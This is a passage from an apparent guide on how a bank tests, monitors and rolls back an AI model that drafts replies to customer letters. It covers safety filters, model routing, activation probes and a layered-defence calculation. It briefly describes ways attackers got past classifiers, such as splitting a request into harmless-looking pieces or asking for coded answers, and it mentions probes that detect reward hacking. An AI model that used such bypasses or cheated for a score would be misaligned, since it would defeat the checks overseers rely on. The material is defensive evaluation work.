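- the model declines at most 2% of lawful twins, and at most 2% of letters about fraud, threats and distress;
- these limits also hold with supplied openings, real documents and every language the bank accepts;
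- people have confirmed the judge's verdicts;
- the bank has fixed whatever the search for failures turned up, or a named manager has accepted the risk in writing.

The third condition is a simple way to enforce the one-point rule. The rise in the harmful-response rate can't be larger than the rate of new failures, and two new failures in 750 put the upper limit of that rate at about 0.8%. With three new failures, the limit would be just over 1%.

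Some failures should block release however rarely they occur. If a bank's model reveals one customer's account details to another even once, the bank needs to know why before going ahead with the release.

The bank must also avoid retraining and retesting until a version passes. A model with a true failure rate of 2% in one group has about a 5% chance of handling 150 requests from that group without a failure. If the bank tests ten retrained versions and the true rate stays at 2%, there is a 39% chance that at least one will show no failures in that group. The bank should therefore test each new version on fresh requests and record how many versions it tried.

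| Apparent pass | What may have happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Few harmful answers | The judge doesn't recognise fraud | Have people label a sample of the bank's own answers |
| The model declines when it has documents | The documents didn't contain the harmful detail | Use letters that do |
| No significant change after fine-tuning | The test was too small | Look at the upper limit of the change |
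| Few harmful answers with filters on | The filter is hiding a weaker model | Run the same requests with filters off |
| Very few harmful answers of any kind | The model refuses too much or has lost ability | Test the lawful twins and read some ordinary letters |
| Good results from the fine-tuned model | The bank tested the file before compressing it | Test the file that the servers load |
| A clean result after many rounds of fixes | Luck, or training that fitted the test | Use requests that nobody has used before |

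## Filters around the model, and when to test again

The bank's limits on harmful responses apply with the filters off, but its staff will use the assistant with the filters on. A filter can stop a harmful answer from the model, but it can also block a letter the model would have handled well. Both effects can change after release, even if the model stays the same.

### Classifiers before and after the model

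An input filter can stop a harmful request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output filter checks the answer itself but may lack the context needed to classify it. For example, "Change the date and use the new account number" is harmless if the user is correcting a form but harmful if they are altering somebody else's invoice.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier pair of Anthropic filters. Some hid a harmful request in pieces that looked harmless, and others had the model answer in coded language. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request. This took 50% more computation, so the team ran a lighter classifier on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the first flagged. In the final version, which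 guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first classifier flagged about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

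The cost of running filters has fallen a lot, and this is easy to verify. The evidence on security is thinner, because the last three systems had only one, two or five bypasses each, too few to rank them. Even so, filters have become much more practical since the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter that blocked 0.05% of the bank's 3,000 monthly letters would block one or two a month. A fraud filter would probably block far more, because so many of the letters describe fraud. The bank has to measure how many on its own mail.

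### Routing a request to another model

A filter can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that trigger a switch from Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, to another model. Opus 4.8 takes over for offensive cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for much of biology and some work on developing language models. The classifiers that detect these subjects also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a customer's letter could trigger a switch even if the employee typed only "summarise this".

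Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. At launch, the margin included almost all of biology. An August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic widened the margin in cybersecurity after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards in June. It trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more ordinary coding requests.

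A company that uses such a service needs to test two models and know which one answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June even professional testers couldn't readily tell. Automatic switching is off by default for software that calls Fable through Anthropic's programming interface. With switching off, a blocked request returns the code for a successful call and a note of why the model stopped. A program that checks only the code might miss the block and file an empty summary.

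A company that downloads a model has to build any routing itself. The bank already passes refused letters to a named member of staff, and it can send filtered letters to the same person.

### Monitors that read internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states as it works. The model computes these states anyway, so a probe uses far less compute than having a second language model read the text. Google has added probes to its production Gemini services, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

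In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe scores every token for harm, using earlier tokens as context. The team set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running the probe on an extra GPU slowed output by 0.6%. The team labelled the training and test passages with the same automatic procedure, which may favour the probe.

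Goodfire has built similar probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes can detect this in real time. Goodfire is also building monitors for harmful intent with NVIDIA, which were still in development on December 1, 2026, according to IT之家. These monitors could suit companies that run their own models, like the bank.

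A probe is calibrated for one set of weights. Fine-tuning and compression shift the model's internal states, so a threshold that suits the downloaded model may be wrong for the adapted one. The signal may still survive adaptation, since Zhao and colleagues found that internal signs of harmfulness persisted after training that removed refusals. But Jiang and colleagues built models with a hidden weakness that a classifier of internal states failed to detect. The bank should recalibrate any probe after each retraining.

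Other monitors work after the answer has gone out. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude receives a short instruction after each reply to record whether the request was harmful, whether it refused and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. But a model that didn't recognise a disguised request when answering it may not recognise it afterwards either.

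### Do good filters make depth unnecessary?

If every message passes through a good filter, a company might reasonably spend its money on the filter instead of on recovery training. A developer can replace a filter in days without retraining the model, as Anthropic did in June, and fine-tuning the model leaves an external filter intact.

The opposing argument is that filters are missing or weak where depth matters most. Scale AI points out that a model on a network cut off from the internet runs without the provider's filter. The company can install its own filter but has to maintain it without the provider's updates. A downloaded copy of a model has no filter unless its new owner adds one, and an internal job can bypass the bank's filter. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

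How much this last point matters is partly arithmetic. The share of harmful requests that get through is

(share on which the model fails) × (share of those failures that the filter misses)

Suppose the model fails on 5% of harmful requests and an input filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 5% × 10% = 0.5% get through. If the filter misses 60% of the requests on which the model fails, 3% get through, six times as many. The filter's overall miss rate can be 10% in both cases, as the counts for 1,000 harmful requests show:

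| | Filter catches | Filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent: model refuses** | 855 | 95 |
| **Independent: model fails** | 45 | 5 |
| **Overlapping: model refuses** | 880 | 70 |
| **Overlapping: model fails** | 20 | 30 |

A vendor that reports a 10% miss rate therefore hasn't told the bank how much the filter adds. These two rates alone allow any result from 0% to 5%.

The figures for Beam allow a rough check of whether the probe fails independently of the model. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, so it missed about 7% of the attacks that had beaten the model. It also missed about 7% of harmful passages overall, as we would expect if the failures were independent. This is encouraging, but the attackers had been trying to beat the model and hadn't faced the probe. Alfano and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked if the probe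 flagged it by the end of the answer, even though part of the answer might already have reached the user.

It probably helps if the layers work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. They didn't measure whether the probe tended to miss the same cases where the model failed to refuse, which is the overlap that matters here.

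The bank measures this overlap directly by testing with the filters off and on. In the first trial the model failed 15 times, and if one of those failures got past the filter, the miss rate was about 7%. With so few failures, the true rate could be as high as 32%. The bank can improve the estimate by saving failures from rejected versions and from its skilled testers, and running them all through the filter.

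Both the filter and the model's refusals are useful in this calculation. A model that refused nothing would let through 10% of harmful requests behind this filter. The two layers together let through 3% even when their failures overlap heavily, compared with 5% for the model alone. Coverage matters as much as overlap. If a fifth of harmful requests arrived through a job that bypassed the filter, the share let through with independent failures would rise from 0.5% to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. A good filter may be the best next addition for a chatbot with a single entry point that the filter can cover. For a model on an isolated network or one that others will download, deep alignment comes first.

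### What should trigger a new test

When the model, its filters, its documents or its users change, the bank should repeat the tests that the change could affect.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base version | Everything, starting with the signature; retrain the adapter and any probe |
| New or retrained adapter | The full release test; recalibrate any probe |
| Different compression or serving software | The same requests through both versions, then the release limits on the new one |
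| New system prompt, or a change in whether the model reasons before answering | The fixed set, with filters off and on |
| New tool | Tests with dummy accounts, including planted instructions |
| New source of documents | Harmful and lawful requests about those documents |
| New user group or language | Fresh requests written with people from that group |
| New filter or threshold | Stored model failures and lawful letters |
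| Hosted model, with or without notice | A small fixed set every week, and the full set after any unexplained change |

Hosted models need a weekly check because their behaviour can change while their name stays the same. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. The technology blog Tech Jack Solutions reports that one of its safeguards at first silently reduced the quality of some answers, and that from June 11 the service instead switched models openly and gave a reason that software could log. On June 12 Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because of US export controls. It returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The biology classifier changed on August 6 on Anthropic's own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so two companies using Fable 5 that month could have had different filters.

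The suspension lasted 19 days, so a company that depends on a hosted model also needs a replacement that it has already tested.

### Two sets of requests and a log

The bank needs two sets of requests for repeated testing. One is a regression set, which stays fixed so that a change in the results reflects a change in the system. The 500 harmful requests from the first trial, with their lawful twins, would suit this set, since the engineers have already seen them. For the same reason, a good score on this set becomes less convincing with every round of fixes.

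The hidden set supplies fresh requests for each release decision. A custodian outside the engineering team keeps a large pool and draws at least 750 harmful requests at random, along with their twins. Drawing randomly from one pool keeps results comparable from quarter to quarter. Once the engineers have seen a request, it moves to the fixed set and can't return. The custodian also has to add new kinds of request, or the pool will gradually stop resembling what people ask.

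The log shows what people actually ask. For each reply, the bank should record the model and filter versions, any refusal, and the layer that caused it. A reviewer reads every refusal and marks it as right or wrong. Wrongly refused requests, with customers' details removed, become new lawful requests for testing.

Reading refusals won't reveal the harmful requests that succeeded, and random sampling rarely will. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. A monitor can flag suspicious replies for the reviewer. With a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 30 of the bank's 3,000 letters a month, few enough for one person to read.

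Some misuse shows only across many sessions or accounts, as when somebody uses a stolen password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service for hosted models that looks for such misuse over time. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review the flags. Large US banks helped design the service. The bank in the example already holds its logs, but it has to build the detection itself and limit how long it keeps customers' data.

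### Rollback and sign-off

The bank should decide before release what would make it withdraw a version. Otherwise people will argue about the threshold while the faulty version is still running.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data in a reply, or a tool action nobody authorised | One confirmed case | Roll back at once and disable the function if the cause is unclear |
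| The file on a server differs from the approved one | Any difference | Refuse to load it |
| Harmful answers confirmed by a reader | Two in one group of harms within a month | Roll back |
| Letters that the model or filter refuses | Fewer than 14 or more than 46 a month | Read them, then decide |

The last row assumes the assistant normally refuses 30 letters a month. Chance alone would make that number vary by about √30, or 5.5, and the limits are three times that amount above and below 30. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise, because the model may have stopped refusing letters it used to refuse.

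The bank can roll back only if it has kept the earlier weights, system prompt, filter version and settings together. The earlier version also has to work safely with today's tools. For example, a model that the bank approved before giving it access to payment lookups has never passed a test with that access.

The head of complaints and a risk officer who doesn't report to the engineers should both sign a release. Anyone on call should be able to roll back a release alone, since an unnecessary rollback does little harm. The record should include the file's fingerprint, the results for each request, people's corrections to the judge, the number of versions tried, and any risk that a named manager accepted. If a customer later complains about a letter, the bank can then find out which version drafted it and what the bank knew about that version.

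### One quarter at the bank

In March the bank retrains the assistant on the winter's letters and adds a tool for looking up payments. With filters off, the current version fails on 2 of the 500 fixed requests and the new version fails on 3, which is no reason to stop. Tests with dummy accounts find no unauthorised lookups.

The model fails on one of the 150 fraud requests in the hidden set, and the limit for a set of that size is zero. The engineers point out that one failure in 240 would have passed, but the bank fixed the size in advance, so it can't add 90 requests now. The engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, and the custodian draws another 750 requests. This version fails on none of them and declines 9 of the 750 lawful twins, or 1.2%. It also meets the separate limits for sensitive letters, supplied openings and languages. The head of complaints and the risk officer sign, and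 the record lists this as the second version tried.

In April the assistant refuses 58 letters, well above the limit of 46. The log shows that the model refused 27, about as many as usual, and the input filter blocked the other 31, compared with about 3 in a normal month. The filter's supplier had updated its fraud rules, and the filter was now blocking letters from fraud victims. The bank restores the earlier filter the same day and doesn't change the model. Staff answer the 31 letters by hand and add copies without customers' details to the fixed set. The supplier's next update will have to pass a test on these copies before the bank installs it.
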